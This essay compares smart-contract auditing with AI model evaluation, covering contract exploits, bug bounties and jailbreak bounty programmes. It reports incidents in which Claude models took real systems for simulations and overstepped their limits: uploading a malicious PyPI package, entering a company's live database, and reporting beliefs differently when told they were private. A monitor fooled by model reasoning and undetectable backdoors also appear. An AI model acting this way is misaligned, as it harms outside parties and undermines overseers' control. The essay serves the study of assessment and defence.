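Repairs differ too, because engineers can usually trace a contract exploit to particular lines of code. In the BeautyChain theft, blocking only the amount the attacker used, 2<sup>255</sup> for each of two recipients, would have stopped a replay but not a variant with four recipients and 2<sup>254</sup> for each, whose total also wraps round to zero. The check that Bobadilla and colleagues added takes the number of recipients into account, so it stops both. Replaying the attack confirms that the repair stops it, and reading the condition in the code shows that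 the repair also covers the variants.

Unlike a contract, a model has no faulty line of code to correct. Its developer can train it to refuse the prompt that caused the failure, but it may still comply if the prompt is translated or the same request appears inside a story, so each variant needs its own test.

Testing a repaired model requires running even the original jailbreak prompt more than once. If a jailbreak works on average once in 20 attempts, 20 attempts on the repaired model will all fail 36 per cent of the time even if the repair did nothing. It takes about 60 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

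### Contracts that detect a simulation

A model may also act differently when its input suggests a test. Any clue in the prompt, such as an invented company name or a password left in an unlikely place, can affect what it does.

Testing more prompts does not correct for a model behaving differently when a prompt looks like a test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1 per cent of prompts that look like tests and 1 per cent of those that look real. If 90 per cent of an assessor's prompts look like tests, the measured rate will be 0.19 per cent. If 5 per cent of users' prompts look like tests, the rate in use will be about 0.96 per cent. A million trials would measure the assessor's rate precisely, but that rate would still be about a fifth of the rate in use.

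Ordinary contract code has no comparable tendency, because it only executes. But a dishonest programmer can write a contract that behaves well only in a simulation. Many wallets, the programs people use to hold and send tokens, simulate a transaction before the user approves it. *Security vulnerability in popular web3 transaction simulation solutions*, from the wallet company Zengo, describes a "red pill" attack on this feature. A contract can read the address of whoever produced the current block, but a simulation has no real block, so some simulators set that address to zero. Zengo demonstrated a contract that checked for the zero. In the simulation, a user who sent about 10 cents' worth of one token received about $30 worth of another. On the live chain, the address was not zero, and the contract kept the payment.

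*WalletProbe* (2025) identified 26 real-world contracts, deployed between January and November 2024, whose transfers or calls to other contracts depended on such values. It linked them to about $60,000 in losses.

A clean simulation is therefore weak evidence that a contract is safe if its author may be hostile. The trick still depends on a condition in the bytecode, which anyone can inspect. *WalletProbe* found its 26 cases by searching for conditions that used a few known values. Testers can also supply realistic values, and Foundry copies the block producer's address and the gas price from the live chain. MetaMask and Rabby, the two wallets *WalletProbe* found vulnerable to this trick, now hide simulated results that depend on such values.

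Wallet simulations are less reliable when an attacker changes the contract's state after the simulation runs. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a theft in which the simulation showed the user receiving a tiny payment. The attackers then altered the contract's stored data, and when the user signed about 30 seconds later, the transaction emptied the wallet. Replaying the transaction from the altered state would have revealed the theft, but the wallet could not predict that state when it ran the simulation.

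Nobody can list the values that might reveal a test to a model, because any detail of the text could do so. A model can pick up the condition in training without anyone writing it, and someone can also plant one deliberately. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can hide a trigger that no efficient test will detect, provided that certain cryptographic problems are hard. The proof covers examiners who can only query the model and, for a few simple types of network, examiners who can also read its weights.

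*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the result does not extend to triggers planted only through the labels on training examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the attacker's method and recover the rule behind the trigger. But it is hard for an auditor to obtain those examples before anyone has used the trigger.

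### Models that took real systems for simulations

An accident provided the clearest recent evidence about the gap between test and use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret on a fictional organisation's computers. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic puts on its products.

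In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of these companies leaked a password, and the model used it to enter that company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation.

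Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, about 1 per cent of the model's steps had clearly identified the system as real. The model could recognise the evidence, but its own earlier text and actions led it to interpret that evidence differently during the incident.

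Researchers can restart a model many times from a chosen point in an incident and change the model's input, although they cannot replay the incident as they would a transaction. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5 and for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

| Model | Change to the input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system is real | It says the target may be real in 88% of restarts instead of 11%, but still acts outside the exercise in about 45% |
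| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system is on the public internet | It never uploads the package by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets just before its next step | It stops in 90% of restarts |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three steps earlier | It stops in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is real | It acts against the company in 67% of restarts instead of 69% |
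| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | It does so in 23%, mostly just reading data |

The reminder is much like a fix that works on the prompt its developer tried but fails on a close variant. An assessor who placed the reminder only at the end would have reported that Mythos 5 nearly always respects its limits.

A third model, used only for research, identified during its exercise that it had entered a real company's system, and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it at that point, it stopped in only about 5.5 per cent of attempts, so the original run alone would have given far too favourable a picture of the model. A contract restarted from the same point would have done the same thing every time.

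Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise, with no solution inside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outside system, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs, and the difference between those two is well within chance for samples of this size. The program that ran the exercise was set up to provoke harm, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in use, so these rates are not estimates of how often the models misbehave for customers.

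Both newer models took these actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people or organisations it met as bots or actors.

In these exercises, a model's belief that it was in a simulation seems to have made harm more likely. Assessors usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test and so make the results too favourable. Anthropic expects that problem to grow as models improve. On its own, the effect seen here would make a model look worse in tests than in real use. But a model that mistakes the real world for a test, as Mythos 5 did, behaves the same way in real use. Anthropic suggests that models may be prone to this mistake because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

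Assessors also cannot assume that a model reports its beliefs accurately. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 27 per cent of its answers when told that they were private, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. A monitoring program flagged about half of the model's actions when it could not see the model's reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it could, because it too accepted the claim that the situation was simulated. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it relied on the models' reasoning to conclude that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn that claim and given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to investigate.

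The incidents were also rare. Anthropic found the first three, which spanned six runs, by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have included none of the six about 64 per cent of the time. But Anthropic's audits before release missed the problem mainly because none of their tests combined mixed signs of whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has now added such a test, which will help with this kind of failure but may not reveal other kinds.

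Brundage and colleagues want auditors to ensure that their tests represent real conditions. This is easy and safe for contracts, because a copy of the blockchain contains the real balances and code, and nothing done to the copy affects the original. Anthropic's research model at first inferred that it was working inside a full replica of the internet. No such replica exists, so AI assessors have to choose between an imitation that the model may detect and a real connection through which it can do harm.

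## Immutable code, changing models and how long an audit stays valid

An audit can go out of date when someone changes the system or when attackers learn methods the auditors did not consider. An outdated audit matters less if someone can still repair or withdraw the system. Developers can replace many smart contracts, and they can replace a hosted AI model whenever they like, although the case for copying smart-contract practice assumes that release is hard to undo.

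### What "immutable" means

A service can change even if nobody can edit its contracts' bytecode. A contract is therefore strictly immutable only if nobody can change which instructions run when a user calls it.

Projects that want to be able to replace their code usually use a proxy contract. Users call the proxy, which holds the money and the record of who owns it. The proxy also stores the address of another contract, the implementation, and runs that contract's instructions on its own records. To upgrade the service, an administrator replaces the stored address. Users keep their balances and call the same proxy as before, but the rules may be completely different.

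Anyone who steals the administrator's key can therefore take everything, so projects add other controls. Trail of Bits recommends time locks, pause guardians and rate limits to reduce the damage when a flaw goes undetected.

| Control | What it does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator key | Lets its holder replace the code, for example to repair a flaw | A thief with the key can replace the code too |
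| Time delay | Makes upgrades wait, so that users can withdraw first | Repairs have to wait as well, in full view of attackers |
| Pause switch | Stops withdrawals and other functions during an attack | Honest users can't withdraw either |
| Rate limit | Caps how much can leave in a given period | Large honest withdrawals take longer |

A project can combine these controls, for example by letting a small group pause the contract immediately but making every upgrade wait two days. If someone finds a flaw, the pause protects the money until the repair can take effect. If a thief steals the upgrade key, users have two days to withdraw their money, unless the thief can also pause withdrawals. A contract with none of these controls may still change its behaviour if it relies on one that has them, such as an upgradeable oracle.

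### Aztec Connect, which nobody could repair

Aztec Connect was a rollup, a system that processes transactions away from Ethereum and posts them there in batches. Each batch came with a cryptographic proof that the new balances followed from the old ones. The system also kept users' payments private. Its builder, Aztec Labs, stopped taking deposits in March 2023 and shut down its own servers a year later.

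Until 10 April 2024, only operators approved by Aztec Labs could submit batches. That day, Aztec Labs upgraded the contract to accept batches from anyone, so that customers who had not yet withdrawn could do so without the company. L2BEAT's *Zk.Money v2 (Aztec Connect)*, a public record of the rollup's contracts, shows the proxy switching from version 2 of the code to version 3. Aztec Labs then gave up its emergency powers and transferred ownership to the all-zero address, for which nobody has a key.

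The contract was now strictly immutable. L2BEAT counts this as a protection because no dishonest upgrade could stop users from leaving. It places Aztec Connect in its "no training wheels" category, but warns that these categories do not measure security.

The contract had a flaw. The proof covered every transaction in a batch, but the code that moved real money processed only as many as the submitter declared. On 14 June 2026 an attacker exploited the difference:

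1. The attacker submitted a batch that declared one transaction but contained two: a harmless transfer and a large deposit.
2. The proof covered both, so the rollup's records credited the deposit.
3. The Ethereum contract stopped after the transfer and never checked that anyone had paid the deposit in.
4. In a later batch, the attacker put a withdrawal of the invented balance first, and the contract paid it.

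Rekt's *Aztec Connect* describes seven batches that created false balances and seven that cashed them out, all within one Ethereum transaction. The transaction drained about $2.19 million. The next day, someone used the same flaw from another wallet to take $88,000 more.

BlockSec's *~$5.98M Lost* (2026) reports that the flaw was older than the shutdown, but only approved operators could have exploited it until the April 2024 upgrade let anyone do so. As with Balancer's rounding function, a change elsewhere removed the assumption that had kept the fault harmless. The Defiant's *Aztec Connect Drained of $2.1M Through Deprecated Contract Three Years After Shutdown* reports that the upgrade had no outside audit and attributes this claim to BlockSec, but BlockSec's own analysis does not mention it.

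Blockaid's *$2.19M Drained on Aztec* says the monitoring company detected the attacker's preparations six minutes before the theft but could only publish warnings, because nobody could pause the contract. In 2023, Aztec Labs paid a $450,000 bounty for another critical flaw in the same codebase, which it could fix because it still held the keys.

On 17 June an attacker took about $2.2 million from an Aztec contract retired in 2022. Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* explains that programmers had already removed the faulty code from their repository, but the contract on the blockchain still accepted proofs made with it. An auditor who read only the current repository would have missed the problem.

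Keeping the keys would also have been risky, because anyone who stole them could have emptied the contract without finding a flaw. An investigator known as Specter argued that a team should withdraw the money before abandoning a contract. Aztec Labs had spent a year urging users to withdraw, but some had probably lost access to their wallets, so emptying the contract would have meant moving other people's money without their consent.

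### Euler, which an upgrade made unsafe

Euler was a lending protocol that its developers could upgrade. In 2022 they added a function, `donateToReserves`, that let users give part of their deposit to the protocol's reserve. Euler's other functions for moving a user's assets ended with a solvency check, which cancels any call that would leave the user's debt too large for their collateral. The new function had no such check, even though a donation reduces the user's collateral and leaves their debt unchanged.

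Stephens, who runs the audit firm Veridise, explains that two older features let a thief profit by giving money away. Users could borrow up to 95 per cent of the value of their own deposit, and liquidators could take a borrower's collateral at a discount, which grew to 20 per cent as the borrower's position worsened. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | First account: collateral | First account: debt | Second account: collateral minus debt |
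|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker borrows near the limit | 1,000 | 950 | 0 |
| The first account donates 300 | 700 | 950 | 0 |
| The second account liquidates it at a 20% discount | 0 | 390 | 700 − 560 = 140 |

The attacker began with 50 of their own money (1,000 − 950) and ends with 140. The first account owes 390, which nobody will repay. Euler's reserve has gained 300, so the protocol's net loss is 90, equal to the attacker's profit. Without the discount, the second account would have gained nothing and the attacker would have lost the original 50. The new function lacked the check, but the profit also depended on code that a reviewer of the upgrade might not have been asked to read.

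In March 2023 an attacker used this method, with flash loans, to take about $197 million. Rekt's *Euler Finance* reports that the protocol had six auditors. One was Sherlock, which had reviewed the upgrade and also insured the protocol. It accepted responsibility for missing the flaw and agreed to pay a $4.5 million claim. CryptoPotato reported that another auditor, Omniscia, said the function was outside the scope of all its audits.

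Stephens recommends that reviewers of an upgrade list every function that can change a balance and confirm that each one performs the solvency check. Veridise's automated version of this rule flags only `donateToReserves` in that contract. The firm sells the tool and already knew which function was faulty, but the rule doesn't depend on hindsight, because Euler's other functions already followed it. A programmer could run such a check after every change, which would leave auditors more time to work out how new and old code interact.

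The Euler Foundation's *Special Announcement* (2023) reports that the attacker returned all recoverable funds after negotiations. A blockchain theft can therefore be undone, but undoing this one required the attacker's cooperation.

The audit before deployment is the last chance to correct an immutable contract's code. Aztec Connect's users needed a repair that nobody could make. Developers can correct an upgradeable contract later, but each upgrade can invalidate the auditors' conclusions, and Euler's upgrade left its users less safe.

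### Audits of code that has not changed

Auditors' standards also change. When Trail of Bits reviewed Balancer's linear pools in 2021, it rated the handling of arithmetic "Moderate". Since then, attackers have used rounding errors to empty several protocols, including Hundred Finance in 2023 and Sonne Finance in 2024. The firm now gives a "Weak" rating to any project without a thorough rounding strategy. The same code could therefore get a lower rating today.

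Flaws can also go unexploited for years. On 10 June 2026 someone took about $1.34 million from four retired pools on the exchange Raydium. The pools' code had last changed 1,254 days earlier. The pools paid out reserves × shares returned ÷ total shares. BlockSec explains that the program read the total from an account that the caller supplied, and never checked that it was the right one. The attacker created a counterfeit share token with a supply of one, returned that one share and received all of the reserves (1 ÷ 1).

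Gattermayer and colleagues measured the age of the closest relevant review for the 20 incidents of early 2026 in which the attack ran through audited code. The ages ranged from 3 to 56 months, with a median of 18. Three reviews were less than six months old, nine were 6 to 23 months old, and eight were at least two years old.

These figures don't show how long an audit stays valid, because they again cover only victims. If most audited code in use is more than a year old, most thefts will follow old audits even if age has no effect on risk. Landsman and colleagues found that nearly 80 per cent of hacks came within six months of launch, which suggests that newer code is at greater risk. But their data end in mid-2025, before the latest improvements in AI.

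zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* argues that a three-year-old audit is now "almost worthless" in most cases, even if the project has not changed at all. It cites counts by the security firm PeckShield, which recorded 16 hacks in January 2026, about 40 in each month from April to June, and 50 in August. August's losses were only about half of July's, which fits zkSecurity's view that smaller targets have become worth attacking. The firm sells audits and an AI auditing tool, so it would benefit if projects agreed. The best test of its argument is whether new tools find serious flaws in code that good auditors have already reviewed.

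### What AI finds in audited contracts

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built EVMbench to measure how well AI agents find, repair and exploit contract flaws. It uses about 120 serious flaws from 40 past audits. In the exploit tests, agents send transactions to a private blockchain, and a program checks whether they drained the funds. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71 per cent in February 2026, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, which was released about six months earlier.

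The scores for other tasks were lower. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result for finding flaws, at 45.6 per cent, and that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 41.5 per cent at repairing them. OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stopped looking after they found one flaw, which is all a thief needs, though an auditor should keep looking for others.

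OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the benchmark's "high severity" flaws can't be exploited in practice. When a model reports a flaw that isn't on the benchmark's list, OpenAI can't reliably tell whether it is real or a false alarm. The listed flaws were also public, so they may have been in a model's training data. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, avoided that problem by using contracts that were hacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still produced exploits worth $4.6 million in total.

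*AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, November 2026) describes a test with much newer models. The audit firm Dedaub took eight of its older audits, hid the reports and had AI agents review the same code. Each audit had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days, and together they had found 61 serious bugs (rated medium or above). The AI setups ranged from a single short prompt to systems that search in parallel and try to prove each bug. Dedaub ran the test in June and again about four months later. Six of the audits covered Solidity code and had found 22 of the serious bugs.

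| Share of the 22 Solidity bugs found | June 2026 | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Typical agent | 23% | 45% |
| Best purpose-built agent | 40% | 60% |
| All agents together | 59% | 73% |

Across all eight audits, the agents together found 32 of the 61 serious bugs that the auditors had found, including 6 of the 8 critical ones but only 15 of the 39 rated medium. They also found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed, two rated high and the rest medium. In total, the auditors found 61 of the 77 known serious bugs and the agents found 48.

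The sample is small, and Dedaub ran each agent only once. Its staff also judged which new findings were real. Mansouri concludes that AI agents cannot yet replace an audit. This conclusion suits an audit firm's interests, but it fits the number of medium-severity bugs the agents missed. The original auditors had worked without AI, so the test doesn't measure what people and AI can find together.

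Even so, the results support a weaker version of zkSecurity's claim. Old reports can still be useful, but an attacker can now find serious bugs that careful reviewers missed. A single prompt to a leading model costs between $13 and $22 per 10,000 lines of code, and the most expensive system Dedaub tried costs about $756. These prices are low enough that a project could also search its own old code again whenever a better model comes out. Another search would have done little for Aztec Connect, because its builder could no longer repair the code.

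### Hosted, open-weight and internal models

AI releases differ in who can change or stop them, just as contracts do.

| Release | Who can change it | Who can stop it | Nearest kind of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Its developer | Its developer | A proxy whose administrator can upgrade without delay |
| Open-weight model | Anyone, in their own copy | Nobody, once others have copies | An immutable contract, but only because it can't be recalled |
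| Internal model | Its developer | Its developer, unless someone has stolen the weights | An upgradeable contract in private testing |

The assumption that release is hard to undo holds best for open-weight models. If someone discovers a reliable way to make a published model help with an attack, the developer can release a safer version but can't remove the old one from other people's computers. Aztec's programmers had a similar problem, because the contract still used faulty code that they had deleted from their repository. After the Aztec thefts, the security firm TrustSec asked what an honest researcher should do about a flaw in an abandoned contract, since publishing it also alerts attackers. Someone who finds a dangerous use for an open-weight model faces the same problem.

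Users can't change the code of an immutable contract, but anyone can retrain their own copy of an open-weight model or remove the filters around it. An audit of the original weights stays accurate for exact copies, but a useful pre-release audit also has to consider what people could turn the model into. Contract auditors have no equivalent task, because a modified copy of a lending pool doesn't endanger the money in the original.

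Hosted models have the opposite problem, because developers can change them so easily that an audit is soon out of date. If an assessment takes six weeks and the developer changes the system every two weeks, the system will have changed three times by the time the report appears. L2BEAT could list Aztec Connect's upgrades because they happened in public, but there is normally no public record of changes to a hosted model.

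A model used only inside the company that built it is the easiest to withdraw, although staff may already have given it access to valuable code and real computer systems. If someone steals the weights, the model becomes as hard to recall as one whose weights the developer published.

### Keeping an audit current

AI assessors can copy the practice of tying a report to an exact version. ERC-7512, an Ethereum standard proposed in 2023 and still a draft according to Gattermayer and colleagues, would record each audit on the blockchain, with the audited deployment, the time, a hash and a link. For a proxy, the record would also have to identify the implementation, because a proxy's address can stay the same when its code changes, as Aztec Connect's did.

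A report could also state which events end its validity. Some of them leave the examined component exactly as it was:

| Event | Contract example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| New code beside the old | Euler's donation function | A new tool that lets the model send money |
| Wider access | Aztec Connect accepts batches from anyone | A model for staff becomes available to customers |
| New methods of attack | Thefts that exploit rounding errors | A jailbreak that works on many models |
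| Better tools for finding flaws | AI agents find bugs that auditors missed | A stronger model writes better attack prompts |

The developer would then need a new review, which is harder to limit for a model than for a contract. Programmers can see exactly which lines of a contract an upgrade changes, even if the danger comes from how those lines interact with older code. Further training can alter billions of a model's weights at once, and nobody can tell from reading the changes which behaviours they affect. The assessor therefore has to repeat all the tests. Automated tests are quick to rerun, but expert testing takes about as long the second time as the first.

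A capped launch limits the harm if the auditors were wrong. If a new pool accepts no more than $1 million for its first three months, its depositors cannot lose more than that during those months. The cap has to be in place before large deposits arrive. Aztec Connect's deposit caps were zero by the time of the theft, which kept new money out but didn't protect the millions already deposited.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a staged process in which models are reviewed before they move from research to use by staff, and again before release. Each stage exposes the model to more people, as raising a deposit cap exposes more money. But a deposit cap limits the loss even if everyone has misjudged the code, and a mistaken review provides no such limit. The number of users is also a poor measure of the possible harm, because one person who obtains instructions for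 a weapon can pass them on, and one agent with broad permissions can damage many computers. Limits on what an agent may spend, or which systems it may reach, are closer to a deposit cap. Even the first stage needs such limits, since OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training there now runs without a live internet connection.

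OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If Aztec Connect had still had a pause switch that fast, its operators could have used it within Blockaid's six-minute warning. Without a warning, they would have been too late, because the first theft took only one transaction. An AI agent usually needs many steps to do serious damage, so an emergency stop may be more useful for agents than for contracts.

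The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so a fast stop helps only if monitoring detects the danger in time. When Claude models entered real companies' systems, Anthropic found the first cases by searching past test runs, long after a halt could have helped. A stop also can't retrieve text that a user has already received.

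## Bug bounties and what a flaw is worth to an attacker

An outsider may find a flaw before the developer does, and can then report it, keep quiet, sell it or use it. Developers offer bug bounties to make reporting the most attractive choice. Whether a bounty is large enough depends on what the flaw is worth to an attacker, which is much clearer for a smart contract than for a trained model.

### Why a contract flaw has a price

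A thief who exploits a lending pool receives the money as soon as the code runs. *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions* (Len, 2024) contrasts this with conventional software, where hackers often have to demand cryptocurrency from the victim. Anyone can attempt an exploit, because a contract's open functions accept calls from any address. The pool's balance is also public, so the person who finds a flaw and the project can agree on roughly how much it could cost.

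A typical smart-contract bounty programme lists the contracts it covers and grades flaws by their consequences, with direct theft of users' money at the top. The finder must supply a working exploit and test it on a private copy of the blockchain, never on the live contract. For critical flaws, many projects offer 10 per cent of the funds at risk, up to a cap. In 2022 the bridge Wormhole paid one of the largest known bounties, $10 million, to a researcher known as satya0x. Thieves had taken $326 million from the bridge through a different flaw earlier that year.

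Some people go further and rescue money during an attack by copying the thief's method and moving the remaining funds to safety. This may be a crime if nobody gave them permission. The Security Alliance, a non-profit, publishes a safe-harbour agreement that projects can adopt in advance. It authorises rescuers to act once an attack has begun, specifies where they must send the money and sets their reward. The agreement can stop a project from suing its rescuers, but it can't stop a public prosecutor from charging them.

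### The finder's choice

Suppose someone has found a flaw and cares only about money. Reporting it earns the bounty, B. Exploiting it yields the sum V, but the thief has only a chance q of keeping it, because exchanges may freeze the money or investigators may trace it. The thief also faces an expected penalty L, which is the cost of punishment multiplied by its probability. Reporting pays better if

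B > qV − L

In a hypothetical case, V is $100 million, q is 0.3 and L is $5 million. The theft is worth 0.3 × 100 − 5 = $25 million on average, so the bounty would have to exceed that. A bounty of 10 per cent of the funds at risk is only $10 million, which would be enough only if q, the chance of keeping the money, were below (10 + 5) ÷ 100, or 15 per cent. If the bounty were capped at $1 million, q would have to be below 6 per cent.

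Nobody knows q or L precisely, and they vary from person to person. A security engineer who works under a real name has a career and perhaps their freedom to lose, and may not know how to launder $100 million, so a modest bounty can sway them. State-backed thieves face almost no penalty because their own government protects them, so a bounty would have to be worth nearly as much as they expected to keep. Immunefi reports that investigators attributed the Kelp DAO theft to the Lazarus Group, which is linked to North Korea, and the Drift theft to a six-month North Korean operation.

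Many finders would never steal, whatever the sum. Their decision is whether to look for flaws at all. Searching is worth their time if p × B exceeds what the search costs them, where p is the chance of finding a qualifying flaw and B is the bounty. An engineer who gives up $100,000 of other work for a 1 per cent chance of success needs a bounty of at least $10 million to break even.

### Whether higher bounties would stop hacks

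*Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*, by the security researcher samczsun, makes the best-known case against raising bounties. samczsun wrote it after thieves robbed Balancer, Yearn and other thoroughly audited projects. Thieves sometimes return most of the money and keep about 10 per cent, which the industry calls a "whitehat bounty", so commentators ask why projects don't offer 10 per cent before a theft. samczsun answers that a project may spend its own treasury but not its users' deposits, and that depositors accept losing a tenth only when the alternative is losing everything. A project with $1 billion in deposits and a $20 million treasury therefore cannot offer a 10 per cent bounty, which would be $100 million.

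A bounty that grows with deposits also gives finders a reason to delay reporting. Suppose a finder could earn $2 million by reporting a flaw today, but expects deposits to double by next year and raise the bounty to $4 million. Waiting earns more on average if the chance that someone else finds or fixes the flaw in the meantime is below one half, but it leaves depositors exposed.

samczsun doubts that more money would attract many more skilled searchers either. Few people can find flaws in complex protocols, and they work where they expect a return. In code that experts and thieves have studied for years, the chance of finding anything seems so small that no practical sum would justify the effort. A project must also keep the bounty money in reserve for a single flaw, when it could spend the same amount on several audits. samczsun therefore wants projects to repeat their audits every year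 and to have auditors examine the whole deployment.

The point about reserves is weaker than it looks, because a project keeps the money if nobody finds a flaw. If it offers $5 million and has a 5 per cent chance of paying it in a given year, the expected cost for that year is $250,000. An audit costs the same whether or not it finds a flaw. Balancer's history doesn't clearly favour audits either, since neither its many audits nor the $1 million bounty it paid in 2023 prevented the later theft.

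AI has also made it cheaper to search for flaws. If a simple AI search of 10,000 lines costs about $20, as in Dedaub's test, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning a $20,000 bounty is enough to cover the cost, not counting the cost of checking false alarms. That undermines the claim that no practical sum would make people look at old code. Cheaper searches also help thieves, so the project's safety still depends on who finds the flaw first.

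A simple model shows how much a bounty might help. If honest searchers would find a flaw at a rate *h* and thieves at a rate *t*, the chance that an honest searcher comes first is

h ÷ (h + t)

If honest researchers and thieves find flaws at equal rates, the chance that an honest researcher finds a given flaw first is one half. Doubling the honest effort raises it to two-thirds, and quadrupling it raises it to four-fifths. A larger bounty can therefore reduce thefts without changing any thief's mind, though each further increase helps less. Landsman and colleagues found fewer breaches at protocols with bounties, but could not establish that the bounties caused the difference. samczsun is right that a project shouldn't rely on an honest researcher finding the flaw first, especially when a fresh audit could remove it before the search begins.

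### Audit contests

An audit contest pays many people to search for flaws before launch. The project publishes its code, researchers have a few weeks to submit the flaws they find, and judges divide a prize fund according to how severe the flaws are. Len, writing for Runtime Verification, cites zkSync, an Ethereum scaling project that put $1.1 million of its $5 million security budget into one contest. One researcher won more than $500,000 in that contest.

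If several people report the same flaw, they share the reward. Len has seen common low-severity findings pay less than a dollar each. The rule encourages researchers to look for rare, serious flaws of the kind they know best and then move on to the next contest. Nobody has to read the dull parts of the code, so a project can't tell whether a file with no reported flaws is safe or everyone skipped it.

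Contests also compete for the same few experts. In August 2024, Len counted ten contests running at once on the five main platforms. Four recent contests covered an average of 5,342 lines of code and lasted two or three weeks, and some may have attracted only beginners. One project's lead developer was busy for most of the first two weeks answering entrants' questions. Len recommends spending at most half of the initial security budget on a contest and having an audit firm review the code before and after it. Runtime Verification sells such reviews, but the concern about unread code follows from how contests pay.

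### What AI developers pay for

AI developers usually separate flaws in their ordinary software from flaws in what their models do. As of May 2026, the rules of Anthropic's security bounty resemble those of smart-contract bounties. A report needs a working proof, and only the first report of a flaw earns a reward. Jailbreaks are out of scope. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI increased its security rewards in November 2026. Critical flaws in core products earn up to $30,000 and exceptional ones up to $100,000, before bonuses.

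Developers looking for jailbreaks have mostly run short programmes with selected participants. Most pay for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many questions. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for each universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. This programme was closer to an audit contest than to a standing bounty because the search came before deployment.

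OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from April to June 2026. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to five biological safety questions with a single prompt. The company vetted participants, and a non-disclosure agreement covered everything they found. An earlier programme, OpenAI's *Testing universal jailbreaks for biorisks in ChatGPT Agent*, had the same top reward but set ten questions. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get answers to all ten with several prompts.

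Anthropic has published the fullest results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers a bounty programme and a week-long public demonstration, and a later post gives totals for an improved system.

| Test | Valid finding | Participants and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty programme, up to $15,000 | One jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions | 183 people, more than 3,000 hours over two months | None |
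| Public demonstration, February 2025 | Detailed answers to all eight questions, with a larger prize for a universal jailbreak | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, more than 300,000 chats | Four entrants answered all eight, one with a universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid |
| Testing of the improved system | Universal jailbreaks and other high-risk flaws | More than 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One high-risk flaw, no universal jailbreak |

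These results depend heavily on what counted as valid. In the demonstration, all 339 participants got past the first question, but only four got past the last. An attacker who wanted only one dangerous answer might have been satisfied much earlier. In other ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack, because participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the safeguards unchanged all week.

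The pay was also low for skilled work. The $55,000 comes to about $15 for each hour participants spent, and nearly all of them earned nothing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that salaried specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but thousands of unsuccessful hours in a bounty programme don't show how long the best attackers would need.

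OpenAI (2026) opened a public bug bounty programme for safety problems in March 2026. It covers attacks in which an attacker's text tricks an AI agent into taking harmful actions or leaking a user's data, but excludes jailbreaks. The top reward is $7,500, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To qualify, an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though it would hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read the attacker's web page.

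*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this threshold and the programme's record. It counts only six rewards, with a recent average of $250, the minimum payment. The post says the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust, but adds that too few people may know of the programme, or that OpenAI may be too strict. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected and why. The post lists top rewards of $35,000 for jailbreaks at Anthropic and $20,000 for AI flaws at Google, whose programme also excludes jailbreaks.

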